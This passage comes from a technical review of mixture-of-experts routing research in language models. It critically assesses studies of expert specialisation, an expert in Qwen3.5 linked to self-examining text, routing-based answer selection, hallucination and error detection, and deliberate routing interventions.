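In six models, classifiers trained on the visible part predicted the top-ranked expert at the same layer about 99 percent of the time, but at the next layer only about 35 percent of the time. Classifiers trained on the blind part predicted the next layer's top-ranked expert about 65 to 75 percent of the time. They also predicted the top-ranked expert at the same layer about 67 percent of the time, although the blind part cannot influence that choice.

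Language, token identity and position were also easier to read from the blind part than from the visible part, especially in the middle layers. Ye and colleagues conclude that routing in those layers depends on a more abstract function. But the visible part is much smaller and may contain less information of every kind, and they do not compare it with a random part of the same size. The high overlap between identical tokens in Qwen3.5 also suggests that routers respond to token identity or to something closely tied to it.

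Ye and colleagues' main example is the colon. They had language models write texts that use it in three ways: before a type in Python code (`a: int`), before a list ("the following information: user ID"), and in times such as 09:30. They plotted 500 paths of this token through the 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, recording only the top-ranked expert at each layer. The paths for the three uses formed visibly different bundles. The token was the same throughout, so the context must have caused the difference.

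The plot does not show which aspect of the context was responsible. The three uses also differ in their neighbouring tokens, which are code, prose and digits, so a router that responded only to those tokens would separate them too. The same problem affects the "bank" example in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, where the few experts shared by the river and finance senses seemed to handle grammar.

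In a larger analysis, Ye and colleagues ran about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish text through gpt-oss-20b and grouped tokens that had the same top-ranked expert at every layer from 8 to 16. One group contained "overseas" and two Chinese words with that meaning, and another contained "cholesterol", "sugar" and the Spanish "grasa" (fat). Gu and colleagues found similar groups in their own models. Some paths mostly handled punctuation, while others mostly handled people's names, verbs such as "said", or expressions of time.

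To find out where this grouping comes from, Ye and colleagues sorted the visible parts of the hidden states into 32 clusters at each of the nine layers, then grouped tokens that shared a cluster at every layer. They did the same with the blind parts and with the complete hidden states. An automated judge found at least 95 percent of the groups interpretable in all three cases, but the groups based on the visible parts were more varied. Ten tokens from one of these groups included 4.3 distinct ones on average, compared with 1.1 for the blind parts and 1.4 for the complete states.

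The visible part groups different words with related meanings, while the blind part mostly groups repetitions of one word. This supports the idea that routing captures some meaning beyond wording. It does not show that paths are more consistent than single experts, because Ye and colleagues did not score single experts the same way.

Paths also have an advantage that comes from group size rather than from how models work. Nine layers with 32 experts each allow about 35 trillion top-1 paths, so usually very few tokens share one, and small groups tend to be uniform. However, most of the full-length paths that Gu and colleagues recorded occurred only once, so a label for one would almost never apply again.

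### Where the accounts conflict

The studies looked at different parts of the same process.

| Study | Unit | Tokens examined |
|---|---|---|
| *The Illusion of Specialization* | Small group of experts at one layer | Last token of each question or text |
| Herbst and colleagues | Single expert | Tokens where its output is largest |
| Lasy and colleagues | Single expert | Tokens where its main features are active |
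| Ye and colleagues | Top-ranked expert at each of several layers | All tokens in a sample of web text |

One expert could fit the first three descriptions. It might run at the end of every exam question, have its largest effect on LaTeX brackets, and mostly process a mixture of other tokens.

Mixed experts can also form consistent paths. Suppose one expert handles chemistry and cooking, and an expert at the next layer handles chemistry and football. Either expert alone leaves two possible subjects, but a token that goes to both is probably about chemistry. The same reasoning applies to experts that run together at one layer, but a top-1 path includes only the highest-scoring one.

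If the standing committee takes most of the routing on ordinary text, little is left for specialists, which conflicts with the other findings. Evidence from last tokens cannot establish that the committee takes that much of the routing.

The sharper conflict is over whether a short functional label captures an expert well enough. Herbst and colleagues say it does, while Lasy and colleagues say it captures only one of several uses. Short labels score low on more varied passages, which favours Lasy and colleagues. This matters for claims about individual experts, such as the one in *Expert 114* about an expert in Qwen3.5, because finding that an expert runs for one kind of text does not show that it runs only for that kind.

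### Testing labels on unseen text

In a fairer test, researchers would write all the labels from one collection of text, keep them to a fixed length, and use them to predict which experts run for each token in another collection. Lasy and colleagues' test comes close, but its negative passages contain no tokens that went to the expert. Since an average gpt-oss-20b expert handles one token in eight, such passages are unusual and probably easier to recognise than ordinary tokens that the expert skips.

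The predictions would need to be compared with two simple baselines, one that always guesses the experts that run most often and one that uses only the current and previous tokens. If a standing committee of experts dominates, the first baseline should be hard to beat on any subject. If each expert has one narrow task, a one-sentence label should cover most of the tokens it handles, including those where its output is small. If each expert has several unrelated uses, such a label should miss most of these tokens, and each use added to the label should cover more.

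A test of paths would check whether a token's path so far predicts its next expert better than its current expert alone does. Path labels should also apply to new wording, so a label written from English text should still work on Chinese. To rule out small group size as the explanation, the comparison should include equally small groups formed from complete hidden states.

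## Expert 114 and self-examination in Qwen3.5

The most detailed attempt to link a single expert to a single kind of output is *Expert 114* (June 2026), a study of expert 114 at layer 14 of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Its author is Jeffrey Shorthill, the developer who withdrew his finding about entropy and prompt complexity. He found that the router scores this expert highly when the model writes about its own interior as if from the inside, a style he calls inhabited self-examination. A made-up example is "As I look for the next word, I notice several competing." A textbook account of how language models choose words would not count.

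The results suggest the expert's score tracks this style, but they do not show that the expert produces it. Shorthill himself says they are not evidence of machine experience.

Shorthill asked whether a router reflects the kind of text a model is writing, as well as the text it was given, so he studied text that the model generated. PulseAugur's *Qwen3.5-35B-A3B router shows specific expert for self-reflection* excerpts his journal of the experiments, dated 6 June. He describes the journal as an experiment history, "not a publication claim".

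### Recovering the router's row

The main analysis uses the expert's router logit, not the routing code, so it also covers tokens for which expert 114 did not run.

An expert's logit is its row in the router's matrix multiplied by the token's hidden state. Shorthill recorded pairs of hidden states and logits, then worked backwards to the row. In the toy layer, suppose expert 6's row is an unknown (a, b). The hidden state (2, 1) gave it a logit of 1.5, and (−1, 2) gave it 0.5, so

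2a + b = 1.5 and −a + 2b = 0.5

The only solution is a = 0.5 and b = 0.5, which is the expert's actual row.

In Qwen3.5 a row has 2,048 numbers, so this takes at least 2,048 tokens whose hidden states are not combinations of one another. Rounding errors also mean that no row fits every recorded logit exactly. Least squares picks the row w with the smallest total squared error, where gᵢ is the logit recorded for token i and hᵢ is its hidden state:

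total error = Σ (gᵢ − w · hᵢ)²

The model's weights are public, so anyone can compare the estimate with the row stored in the model's files, after accounting for the rescaling the model applies before the router.

The row defines a linear axis, and w · h is a hidden state's position on it. On expert 6's axis, the two toy tokens are at 1.5 and 0.5. One way to score a whole text is to average its tokens' positions.

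### How well the axis separates the texts

On this axis, *Expert 114* reports a Cohen's d of 3.88 between self-examination texts and control texts with matched vocabulary, and no overlap between the two groups. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the pooled standard deviation. With a d of 3.88, a cut-off halfway between the averages would misclassify about 3 percent of texts if both groups' scores were normally distributed with equal spread. By comparison, the gap between Avinash's same-task and different-task signatures was 1.44.

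Because the two groups of sentences have matched vocabulary, a difference in word counts cannot easily explain this result, which makes it stronger than most of the links between routing and behaviour described so far. The groups still differ in meaning, and a classifier given whole sentences might separate them just as well. The result shows that the hidden state at layer 14 contains the distinction, but not that routing provides information a reader of the text would miss.

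"No overlap" is a weaker claim when the groups are small. With normal distributions and a d of 3.88, two groups of 20 texts would have no overlap a little more than half the time, but two groups of 100 would almost certainly overlap.

The second issue is selection, since expert 114 is one of 10,240 layer-expert pairs. Even if no expert had any real connection to the style, comparing two groups of 20 texts on every pair would produce a maximum d of about 1.4, assuming independent tests. With only 5 texts in each group, the maximum would be about 4.5. Chance selection could therefore produce a value of 3.88 from a handful of texts, but not from several dozen. Measuring the axis on texts not used to choose the expert would remove this concern.

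### The 21.68-fold ratio

Shorthill first reported that Expert 114's routed weight, which counts as zero when the expert does not run, was 21.68 times as high in self-examination text as in the comparison text. He later concluded that top-k selection had inflated this ratio and moved it to a footnote.

The inflation comes from the selection threshold. Suppose an expert's logit is normally distributed across tokens, and the expert runs whenever its logit exceeds a fixed threshold. The table shows the effect of raising the average logit by 1.5 standard deviations.

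| Share of tokens using the expert before the rise | Share after the rise | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 20 |
| 10% | 59% | 6 |
| 30% | 84% | 3 |

The router's scores change by the same amount in each row, but the ratio is far larger when the expert seldom ran on the control text. A moderate shift in such an expert can therefore produce a 20-fold ratio. Cohen's d on the logits avoids this problem because it includes every token, whether or not the expert ran.

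### What Shorthill ruled out

Self-examination text differs from other text in many ways, so the axis might track something simpler than self-examination. *Expert 114* reports tests that separate the axis from five alternatives. The right-hand column gives the pattern expected under each alternative.

| Alternative | Pattern it would predict |
|---|---|
| Verdict | Text affirming an inner life scores differently from text denying one |
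| Safety or refusal | Refusals score high whatever they are about |
| Topic | Any text about AI and minds scores high |
| Grammatical person | Any text that uses "I" scores high |
| Next-token entropy | Any text whose next word is hard to predict scores high |

Shorthill concludes that the axis responds to text about the model's own interior, and that the score rises as the self-examination becomes more intense. If so, a model that examines itself and denies having feelings could score as high as one that claims to have them.

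The five alternatives omit persona. *The Assistant Axis* describes a direction in the hidden states of several models that tracks how far a model is acting as its default helpful assistant. Steering a model away from that direction makes it more likely to identify as another entity. A model that dwells on its inner life may have moved away from its usual assistant role, and expert 114's axis could partly reflect that move. Measuring the angle between the two directions in Qwen3.5 would be a first check.

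The expert may also have other uses, like the experts that Lasy and colleagues studied. An average expert in Qwen3.5 processes one token in 32, and passages in which language models examine their own interiors make up a far smaller share of ordinary text. Running the model on a broad collection of text and reading the passages that score highest for this expert would help test the label.

The expert's logit also fell a few tokens before a deteriorating reply visibly broke down, which is a small piece of evidence that it may help predict such failures. Its usefulness as a warning depends on how often it falls in replies that continue normally, and on whether the model's next-token probabilities can be used to predict the breakdown equally early.

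### The rock, the thermostat and the cat

In *Expert 114*, a rock and a thermostat both scored above a cat on the axis. If the axis measured how sentient the described thing seems, the cat should have scored highest and the rock lowest.

The score does not follow apparent sentience even among things the model merely describes, so a high score when the model describes itself gives no reason to think it is sentient. Shorthill calls the expert a "register detector", where register means a style of writing suited to a particular purpose.

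The ranking also raises a difficulty for Shorthill's own account. None of the three things is the model's interior, so what the text is about does not by itself explain why the rock and the thermostat outrank the cat. Shorthill's appeal to the intensity of the examination might explain it, if writing about a rock's point of view takes more sustained reflection than writing about a cat's. The axis might instead respond to philosophical writing about minds, which often uses rocks and thermostats as examples, while most writing about cats describes ordinary behaviour. Comparing philosophical and everyday passages about the same cat would help to separate these explanations.

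### Two interventions

The results so far are correlations or predictions. Shorthill also changed the model's computation in two ways to see whether the self-examining style would appear.

In the first intervention, he added the direction associated with the style to the hidden state after the layer-14 router. The model then wrote in that style, so adding the direction was sufficient to produce it. He did not test whether the direction is also necessary, which would require removing it and checking whether the model can still write this way.

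In the second, he forced expert 114's gate open, so the expert ran even when the router would not have chosen it. This did not produce the style by itself.

The first intervention came after the layer-14 router had chosen the token's experts, so the added direction did not need to change whether expert 114 ran for that token. The simplest explanation of both results is that the hidden state carries information about the style, which later layers use to write the text and the router uses to score expert 114. The score would then reflect the style, but changing the score would not change the style. This is why Shorthill calls the expert a readout rather than a demonstrated controller.

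Ye and colleagues' division of the hidden state shows how this could happen. The layer-14 router can respond to at most 256 of the 2,048 dimensions. The direction Shorthill added may lie largely in the remaining dimensions, where it affects later layers without changing any router logit at layer 14. Adding only the part along expert 114's row, and then only the part that has no effect on the router, would show which produces the style.

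Dadfar (2026), in *When Models Examine Themselves*, reported a similar result in Llama 3.1, a dense model with no experts. A direction in that model separates self-referential from descriptive processing and influences the model's introspective writing. It is perpendicular to the known refusal direction, much as expert 114's axis is distinct from refusal. However, Dadfar's direction is 6 percent of the way through Llama 3.1, while layer 14 is about 35 percent of the way through Qwen3.5.

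The failure of the forced gate is weaker evidence than the success of the added direction. In *What MoE Routing Controls*, Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) forced one chosen expert to run at each of 16 middle layers in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Experts associated with religion raised the probability of religious words to 3.45 times its normal level when each had a gate weight of 0.42, typical of a top-ranked expert. The effect disappeared at 0.125, an equal share among eight experts. Forcing a single expert at one layer is a much smaller change, and could fail even if expert 114 helps to produce the style together with experts at other layers. Blocking the expert while the model writes a self-examination would test its contribution more directly.

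### The larger model

Shorthill looked for the same effect in Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a larger model in the same family. In the larger model, expert 114 seems to be linked to computer science, and it is suppressed by the control that amplifies expert 114 in the 35-billion-parameter model.

This is unsurprising because an expert's index is only a label, but it means the number can't be used as a marker of self-examination across models. The larger model may still have an equivalent expert under another number. Shorthill names expert 48 as a candidate but has not validated it.

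### The one-word experiment

In March 2026, Shorthill tested whether routing changes when a prompt refers to the model itself. He wrote 30 pairs of prompts, matched within each pair for token count, in which one prompt said "this system" and the other "a system". In every prompt, he placed the paragraph containing this phrase between two copies of the same paragraph about routing in transformers. He borrowed this arrangement from brain-imaging studies, which alternate a stimulus with a resting condition.

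He ran the prompts through five models and recorded only prefill. He measured the normalised entropy of the router's probabilities, either averaged over all tokens or taken at the last token. The table gives the p-values from a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, with a dash where he reports no significant effect.

| Model | All tokens | Last token |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 0.0000000056 | 0.000089 |
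| GLM-5 | 0.000044 | 0.00046 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | – | 0.011 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.001 | – |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.021 | – |

The Qwen result is consistent across pairs, since the test can give a p-value that small only if at least 29 of the 30 differences have the same sign. The p-value does not measure how large the differences were. Entropy does not identify which experts ran, so these results concern the router's scores and not necessarily its routing codes.

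The last-token results are more informative because the all-token average includes the changed word, which affects the router's scores regardless of what the sentence is about. The last token belongs to the closing paragraph, which is identical in both versions, so a difference there must come from the earlier context. Only three of the five models showed a difference at the last token.

The positions also follow no clear pattern. DeepSeek-V3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 share an architecture, but the effect appeared only at the last token in V3.1 and only in the average in R1. Shorthill suggests that training determines where the effect appears, but says he is not confident. A simpler explanation is that the effect is small or absent in the three weaker models, and that chance determined which measure passed the threshold. Two measures on five models make ten tests, so the Bonferroni threshold is 0.005,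 which the results for DeepSeek-V3.1 and gpt-oss-120b do not meet.

### Controls for the word "this"

Shorthill ran two controls to check whether the word "this" was responsible. The first used 30 pairs about self-referential subjects other than the model, such as Gödel's incompleteness theorems and Escher's staircases, with "this paradox" in place of "a paradox". In DeepSeek-V3.1, the entropy difference went one way in 14 pairs and the other way in 16 (p = 0.685). He also compared the two sets of differences directly, which is the appropriate test, and found a modest gap (d = 0.43, p = 0.025).

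The second control added "your system" in GLM-5. Entropy was higher with "this" than with "a" in 23 of 30 pairs, and higher with "your" than with "a" in 24 of 30. "This" and "your" did not differ detectably (p = 0.40), so the effect in GLM-5 does not depend on the word "this".

Neither control rules out the possibility that the router is responding to whether the middle paragraph continues the subject of the first, rather than to whether the text is about the model. The opening paragraph describes transformer routing, so "this system" can refer back to the system just described, while "a system" introduces a new one. "Your system" also picks out a particular system, and "this paradox" would have nothing in the opening paragraph to refer back to. A researcher could test this explanation by opening with a paragraph about steam engines and comparing "this engine" with "an engine". If the difference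 were just as large, self-reference would not be needed to explain the result.

Another limitation is that Shorthill used copies of the Qwen model and both DeepSeek models compressed to about 2 bits per parameter. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) reports that even 4-bit compression changed the selected set of experts at 40 to 57 percent of layer and token positions in tests on OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Compression does not explain a consistent difference between two prompts run on the same copy, but the original models might not show that difference.

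### One researcher's work

Shorthill has no background in machine-learning research. He completed the one-word experiment for under $600, within ten days of first renting GPUs, and used AI tools for the research, validation and write-up. LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, rejected his post under its rules on AI-assisted writing and quality. The rejection notice identifies no specific error in the experiment, so it is little evidence about whether the data are right.

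To his credit, he withdrew his earlier entropy finding, gave less weight to his most striking ratio, and reported that expert 114's role did not transfer. He also released the code, journals and selected results for expert 114 under an open licence. The main weakness is that the same person chose the expert, designed the controls and interpreted the results.

### What replication would need

A replication of the expert 114 result should start with the uncompressed Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and prompts written by someone who has not seen Shorthill's. Several dozen independent texts in each group would be enough to rule out that the expert was selected by chance. Judges who do not know which condition produced a text should decide whether it counts as self-examination, and a text-only classifier should score the same texts for comparison.

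The interventions need their own controls. Adding random directions of the same length would show whether the style depends on the particular direction or whether any large disturbance makes the model write strangely. Forcing expert 114 to be active at several gate weights, and doing the same with other experts, would make a negative result more informative.

A test on another model should search all the experts for one that tracks the style, then confirm the choice on new text. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a good first candidate because it has the same layout as Qwen3.5. If it was made by training Qwen3.5 further, expert 114 may have kept its function.

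A replication of the one-word experiment should choose one token position in advance, report the effect size, and compare the selected experts as well as the entropy. It should also include the steam-engine control in every model, since Shorthill reports the paradox control for only one.

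## What routing shows about answers and errors

Routing codes can help to pick a good reply from many, flag invented facts and spot mistakes in a solution, without changing how the model runs. But a router computes each code from one hidden state, so the code contains no information that the hidden state lacks. Codes are therefore worth using only if they take fewer resources or are more convenient to use than hidden states, and if they beat a predictor that reads only the text. In the most direct comparison so far, plain codes did worse than both hidden states and a text-only predictor.

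### One token, many contexts

In the fixed-token tests of *Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?*, codes still separated problems in Qwen. In gpt-oss, they still separated levels of reasoning effort at the marker that opens the final answer. The effort levels use the same model weights and differ by one line of the system message, such as "Reasoning: low". The last token read is an unlikely explanation for this separation, because the marker is three tokens long, and when the model produces the second and third, the token it has just read is also the same in every reply. Length is a likelier explanation. Higher effort makes the model reason for longer, so the marker comes later, and routers that responded only to position could separate the levels. Comparing replies of equal length would test this.

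The paper also checked whether codes group replies by their answers. It took 64 replies to each problem, found each reply's nearest neighbour by routing, and counted how often the two gave the same final answer. If a share p of neighbours agree and b would agree by chance, then

purity = (p − b) / (1 − b)

Purity is 0.75 when agreement is 90 percent and chance would give 60 percent. Over the first 16 tokens of the answer, counted from its opening marker, purity averaged 0.86 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. It averaged 0.59 on BRUMO25 and 0.54 on AIME25, two sets of competition mathematics problems. In 16-token windows at random places in the reply, purity was near zero.

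### Routing agreement decoding

A common way to get better answers is to sample many replies and return the most frequent answer. This majority vote fails for computer programs, because two correct programs almost never match character for character. Routing agreement decoding looks for agreement in the routing instead:

1. The model writes 64 replies to one problem, and the serving engine records the selected experts and their gate weights.
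2. In each reply, the method finds the marker that opens the final answer, such as the LaTeX command that draws a box around it.
3. It averages each expert's gate weight over 16 tokens, starting with the marker.
4. It computes the weighted Jaccard overlap for every pair of replies.
5. It adds up each reply's overlaps with its ten nearest neighbours and returns the reply with the highest total.

Suppose there are only five replies and the method uses two neighbours instead of ten.

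| Reply | Answer | Overlap with A | B | C | D | E | Total for two nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 42 | – | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.50 |
| B | 42 | 0.80 | – | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.55 |
| C | 42 | 0.70 | 0.75 | – | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.45 |
| D | 36 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | – | 0.90 | 1.20 |
| E | 36 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.90 | – | 1.20 |

The method returns reply B before anyone needs to read its answer. With one neighbour, D and E would tie for first at 0.90, because they are the most similar pair. Using more neighbours favours larger groups over tight pairs.

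The paper tested ten configurations. Six were gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, each at three effort levels. The other four were Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, each in a version that reasons at length and one that does not. The problems came from four mathematics competitions, GPQA, and the LiveCodeBench set of programming tasks.

| How the reply is chosen | Mathematics and GPQA | Code |
|---|---|---|
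| At random from all 64 | 66.3% | 61.3% |
| At random from replies that contain the answer marker | about 69.4% | about 63.9% |
| By routing at the marker only | 71.1% | 65.3% |
| By routing over 16 tokens | 73.9% | about 66.5% |
| By majority vote | 73.6% | – |

The approximate figures are averages of the paper's results for separate models. On mathematics and GPQA, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between routing and majority voting runs from −0.5 to +1.1 points, so the difference is not statistically significant.

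### How much the window reads the answer

The second row of the table matters because the method ignores replies without an answer marker. Most of these reached the length limit before answering, so leaving them out adds about 3 points without any use of routing. In some configurations, this accounts for nearly all of the gain. For the long-reasoning Qwen3-Next on GPQA, leaving them out added 15.7 points and choosing by routing added 0.1. Majority voting also ignores these replies, so leaving them out does not bias the comparison between the two methods.

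That leaves about 4.5 points for routing over 16 tokens, and some of those points may come from the answer itself. A GPQA answer is one letter and an AIME answer is a whole number of at most three digits, so the window usually covers the whole answer. Nuriyev and Kulp showed that codes reveal most of the tokens a model reads, so the codes being compared probably contain the answer, even though the software never parses it, as the paper stresses. On these datasets, routing agreement over 16 tokens may therefore be close to a majority vote, with codes in place of the answers.

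The marker-only control avoids this problem because it uses only codes that the model computes before it reads any token of the final answer. Choosing a reply by these codes still beats choosing at random among the same replies, but by about 1.7 points instead of 4.5. The paper's conclusion that the marker alone recovers most of the gain is true only if the gain includes the points from dropping unfinished replies. The marker-only result also does not show that routing reveals an answer before the text does, because a model often states its answer in its reasoning before it writes the marker, and attention can carry that statement forward.

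A vote over the 16 tokens themselves would show whether routing carries any information beyond the wording. The paper's baselines are a random choice, majority voting and DeepConf, which uses the model's confidence in its own tokens. None of them uses hidden states.

The method works with very little data. Replacing the gate weights with only the sets of selected experts changed accuracy from 72.4 to 72.1 percent over 15,188 comparisons, which is not a significant difference. Using only the shallowest tenth of the layers lowered accuracy by at most 0.7 points. A tenth of the layers is about five in Qwen3-30B-A3B, so the record for a reply would take 16 × 5 × 8 = 640 bytes.

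Early layers route mostly by token, as Hayashi and colleagues found in Qwen3.5. The early layers' success here therefore fits the idea that the window identifies the answer's tokens. But these layers did about as well at the marker alone, where every reply has the same tokens, so some information about the earlier text must also reach them.

### When the largest group is wrong

Routing agreement measures how many replies resemble one another, not whether they are right. If most replies contain the same plausible mistake, they form the densest group. In the toy example, the method returns B whether or not 42 is correct.

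To measure this, the paper used groups of 16 replies, each with a chosen number correct, from 664 problems that had enough correct and incorrect replies. It compared routing agreement with picking the reply that DeepConf rates most confident.

| Correct replies among 16 | Random choice | Routing agreement | Highest confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3% | 2.4% | 9.8% |
| 4 | 25.0% | 16.8% | 31.1% |
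| 6 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 43.0% |
| 8 | 50.0% | 67.2% | 53.6% |
| 10 | 62.5% | 86.3% | 64.6% |
| 12 | 75.0% | 93.1% | 75.3% |

Routing agreement does worse than chance when few replies are correct and much better than chance when most are. It already beats chance when 8 of 16 replies are correct, probably because the wrong replies split among several answers, so the correct group is the largest. In the full test, cases where the method followed a wrong group of at least 32 replies were concentrated in the hardest GPQA questions.

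Confidence helps most when correct replies are rare. Within a problem, the confidence and routing scores are almost unrelated (average correlation 0.03), so the paper also tried combining them by keeping the more confident half of the replies and then choosing by routing. This scored 74.2 percent on mathematics and GPQA, again too close to majority voting to count as an improvement.

### Programs and software patches

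A substitute for majority voting would be most useful for code, but the gain on code came from gpt-oss. Compared with choosing at random among replies that contained a code block, choosing by routing added 2.9 to 6.9 points in the six gpt-oss configurations. In the four Qwen configurations, the change ranged from −1.6 to +0.9 points.

The result for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B was better on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 real software problems and checks each proposed patch with hidden tests. The model made 16 attempts at each problem, working in many steps. For each attempt, the selection method pooled the experts that ran at the marker ending each step's reasoning. It then chose the attempt whose pooled experts overlapped most with those of its four nearest neighbours. Selection can change the outcome only when some attempts pass and others fail, which happened on 233 problems. On those, selection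 by routing found a working patch 60.5 percent of the time, compared with 55.8 percent for a random choice. Over all 500 problems, the figures were 51.4 and 49.2 percent, and a perfect selector would have reached 69.8 percent.

Longer attempts activate more experts, so length could have produced this result. The paper tested this by selecting attempts according to their number of steps, which did 3.9 points worse than chance. It did not test grouping the patches by the lines they change, which would need no access to the model and might show the same agreement.

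Recording the codes slowed generation by about 7 percent, and choosing a reply from 64 took tens of milliseconds on one processor thread. Generating the extra replies takes the most computation, and majority voting requires them too.

### Detecting hallucinations

A hallucination is a fluent statement that is false or has no support in the evidence. Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano (2026), in *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals*, built a detector called InnerExpert that scores every token of an answer as the model writes it. The detector is a small classifier that reads these signals from every layer:

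| Signal | What it uses |
|---|---|
| Router entropy | The router's probabilities for all experts |
| Expert usage, and two measures of how evenly it is spread | Selections and gate weights, added up over the answer so far |
| Similarity of the selected experts' outputs | Expert outputs and gate weights |
| Variability of each expert's outputs over the answer | Expert outputs and gate weights |
| Hidden-state score and attention score | Signals that dense models also have |

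Expert usage, which supplies 1,024 of the detector's 1,360 numbers per token in OLMoE, is the signal closest to the bare routing code, though none of the signals is the code itself. The two measures of evenness are nearly redundant. If u(e) is expert e's share of the usage, one is 1 − Σ u(e)² and the other is 1 / Σ u(e)², so either can be calculated from the other.

The training data came from OLMoE and Gemma-4-26B-A4B, which each answered 2,318 questions about recent news twice, once with a passage of evidence and once without. Another model, GLM-5.1, marked the hallucinated parts. Its labels matched a human annotator's on 86.5 percent of 200 answers. The tests used 365 news questions from a later period and 200 questions from each of four other collections.

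The figures below are AUROCs averaged over the five test sets. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| InnerExpert, all signals | 0.912 | 0.882 |
| HaluNet, which uses hidden states and token probabilities | 0.901 | 0.851 |
| Semantic Energy, which compares several sampled answers | 0.475 | 0.866 |
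| Best single signal from the routers or experts | 0.884 | 0.693 |
| Hidden-state score alone | 0.722 | 0.817 |

InnerExpert outscored HaluNet by 0.011 on Gemma and 0.031 on OLMoE. The OLMoE margin is fragile because the model hallucinated so often that three of the five test sets each have only 19 to 22 hallucination-free answers out of 400. InnerExpert did better on those three, but HaluNet scored higher on the two sets with more than 90 such answers, 0.953 to 0.928 and 0.881 to 0.786. The comparison also uses the best of five InnerExpert classifiers but only one version of HaluNet, which Fonseca and colleagues had to rebuild from its published description.

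A larger problem is that the detector could score well by detecting only whether the model had been given evidence. In the training data, Gemma hallucinated in 85 percent of its answers without evidence and 13 percent of those with it, so a detector based only on the presence of evidence would score about 0.86 there. The test sets also mix both kinds of answer, and routing is likely to differ between them. In the paper's examples, Gemma's answers with evidence are often just a name or a number, while those without it are whole sentences. Expert usage spreads out as an answer gets longer, so length alone could produce the usage signals. Testing the detector only on answers written without evidence, and comparing it with a detector based on length alone, would show how much of its score depends on evidence and length.

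Fonseca and colleagues did not retrain the classifier without the routing signals, so their results do not show that routing adds anything to the hidden-state and attention scores. With InnerExpert, generation took about three times as long on OLMoE and two and a half times as long on Gemma, while HaluNet added roughly 10 percent. But InnerExpert scores each token, which HaluNet does not. Its token-level AUROC was about 0.75 on both models, compared with 0.55 on Gemma and 0.64 on OLMoE for the best baseline.

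### Codes compared with hidden states

Du, Rossi and Hu (2026), in *RouteVerify*, made the comparison that the other two papers lack. They used 290 pairs of mathematical solutions. The solutions in each pair are identical up to one step, which is correct in one and wrong in the other. They gave each model the problem and the solution through that step, and asked it to judge whether the step was correct. They recorded the model's activations at the step's last token in one middle layer, and trained linear classifiers on them to detect the wrong steps. No problem appeared in both the training and the test data.

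The table gives the AUROC for five of the models. The last column is for the model's own judgement, measured by how much more probable the model made "incorrect" than "correct".

| Model | Router's input | Router logits | Gate weights of selected experts | Set of selected experts | Model's own judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.915 | 0.884 | 0.750 | – | 0.861 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.873 | 0.815 | 0.790 | – | 0.858 |
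| gpt-oss-20b | 0.837 | 0.801 | 0.715 | – | 0.820 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.885 | 0.860 | 0.704 | 0.670 | 0.779 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.872 | 0.818 | 0.743 | 0.701 | 0.806 |

Accuracy falls each time information is removed from the routing record, and the largest drop usually comes from discarding the logits of the experts that did not run. A text classifier that used only the words and word pairs in the step scored about 0.74. It did better than the bare expert sets in both models where Du and colleagues tested them, but worse than the router logits. However, the text classifier had only the step, while the model producing the logits had also processed the problem and the earlier steps. In a separate comparison on Qwen3, routing features scored 0.777 and text features 0.795, a difference that could be due to chance.

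Asking the model is also a strong alternative to using its routing. In Qwen3.6, the model's own judgement outperformed both the router logits and the gate weights, without needing a classifier.

These tests used one layer and one token. A token's full code draws on the hidden states of every layer, so it could contain information that a single hidden state does not. A fair test would train one classifier on the hidden state at the best layer and another on that hidden state plus the full code. If the second classifier did no better on new problems, the code would have added nothing.

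Codes are, however, much smaller than hidden states. At two bytes per number, the hidden state of one token at one layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B takes 4,096 bytes, while the token's code takes 8. That saving may justify losing some information when sorting thousands of long replies into groups, where the bare sets worked as well as the gate weights. For detecting errors, the hidden state is the better choice whenever a researcher can record it.

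## What happens when routing is changed on purpose

A routing code can predict an error without helping to cause it, so researchers have to change the routing to find out whether it affects a model's output. Their experiments show that routing does affect output, though steering a few experts usually changes accuracy by only a percentage point or two. The largest useful effect so far is on how long a model reasons.

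### Ways to intervene

The toy layer's first token has the code {3, 6}, with gate weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The table shows what six interventions would do to it.

| Intervention | Example | Resulting code and gate weights |
|---|---|---|
| Block an expert | Set expert 6's logit below all the others | {1, 3}: 0.18, 0.82 |
| Force an expert | Raise expert 8's logit to match the highest | {3, 8}: 0.50, 0.50 |
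| Nudge an expert | Add half a standard deviation of the logits (about 0.6) to expert 1's logit | {1, 3}: 0.29, 0.71 |
| Amplify an expert | Multiply expert 6's gate weight by 4 | {3, 6}: 0.73, 1.08 |
| Substitute a route | Run experts 1 and 7 instead | {1, 7}: 0.62, 0.38 |
| Restore an output | Replace expert 6's contribution with the one from another run | {3, 6}: unchanged |

Blocking tests whether the model depends on an expert. Forcing tests whether running the expert is enough to produce a behaviour. Nudging is weaker than forcing, because the router can still leave the expert out if its score is too low. Amplifying changes how much a selected expert contributes but does not change the routing code at that layer. Substituting a route tests whether the router's choice was better than the alternatives. Restoring tests whether an expert's output from a normal run repairs a run that the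 researcher has disturbed.

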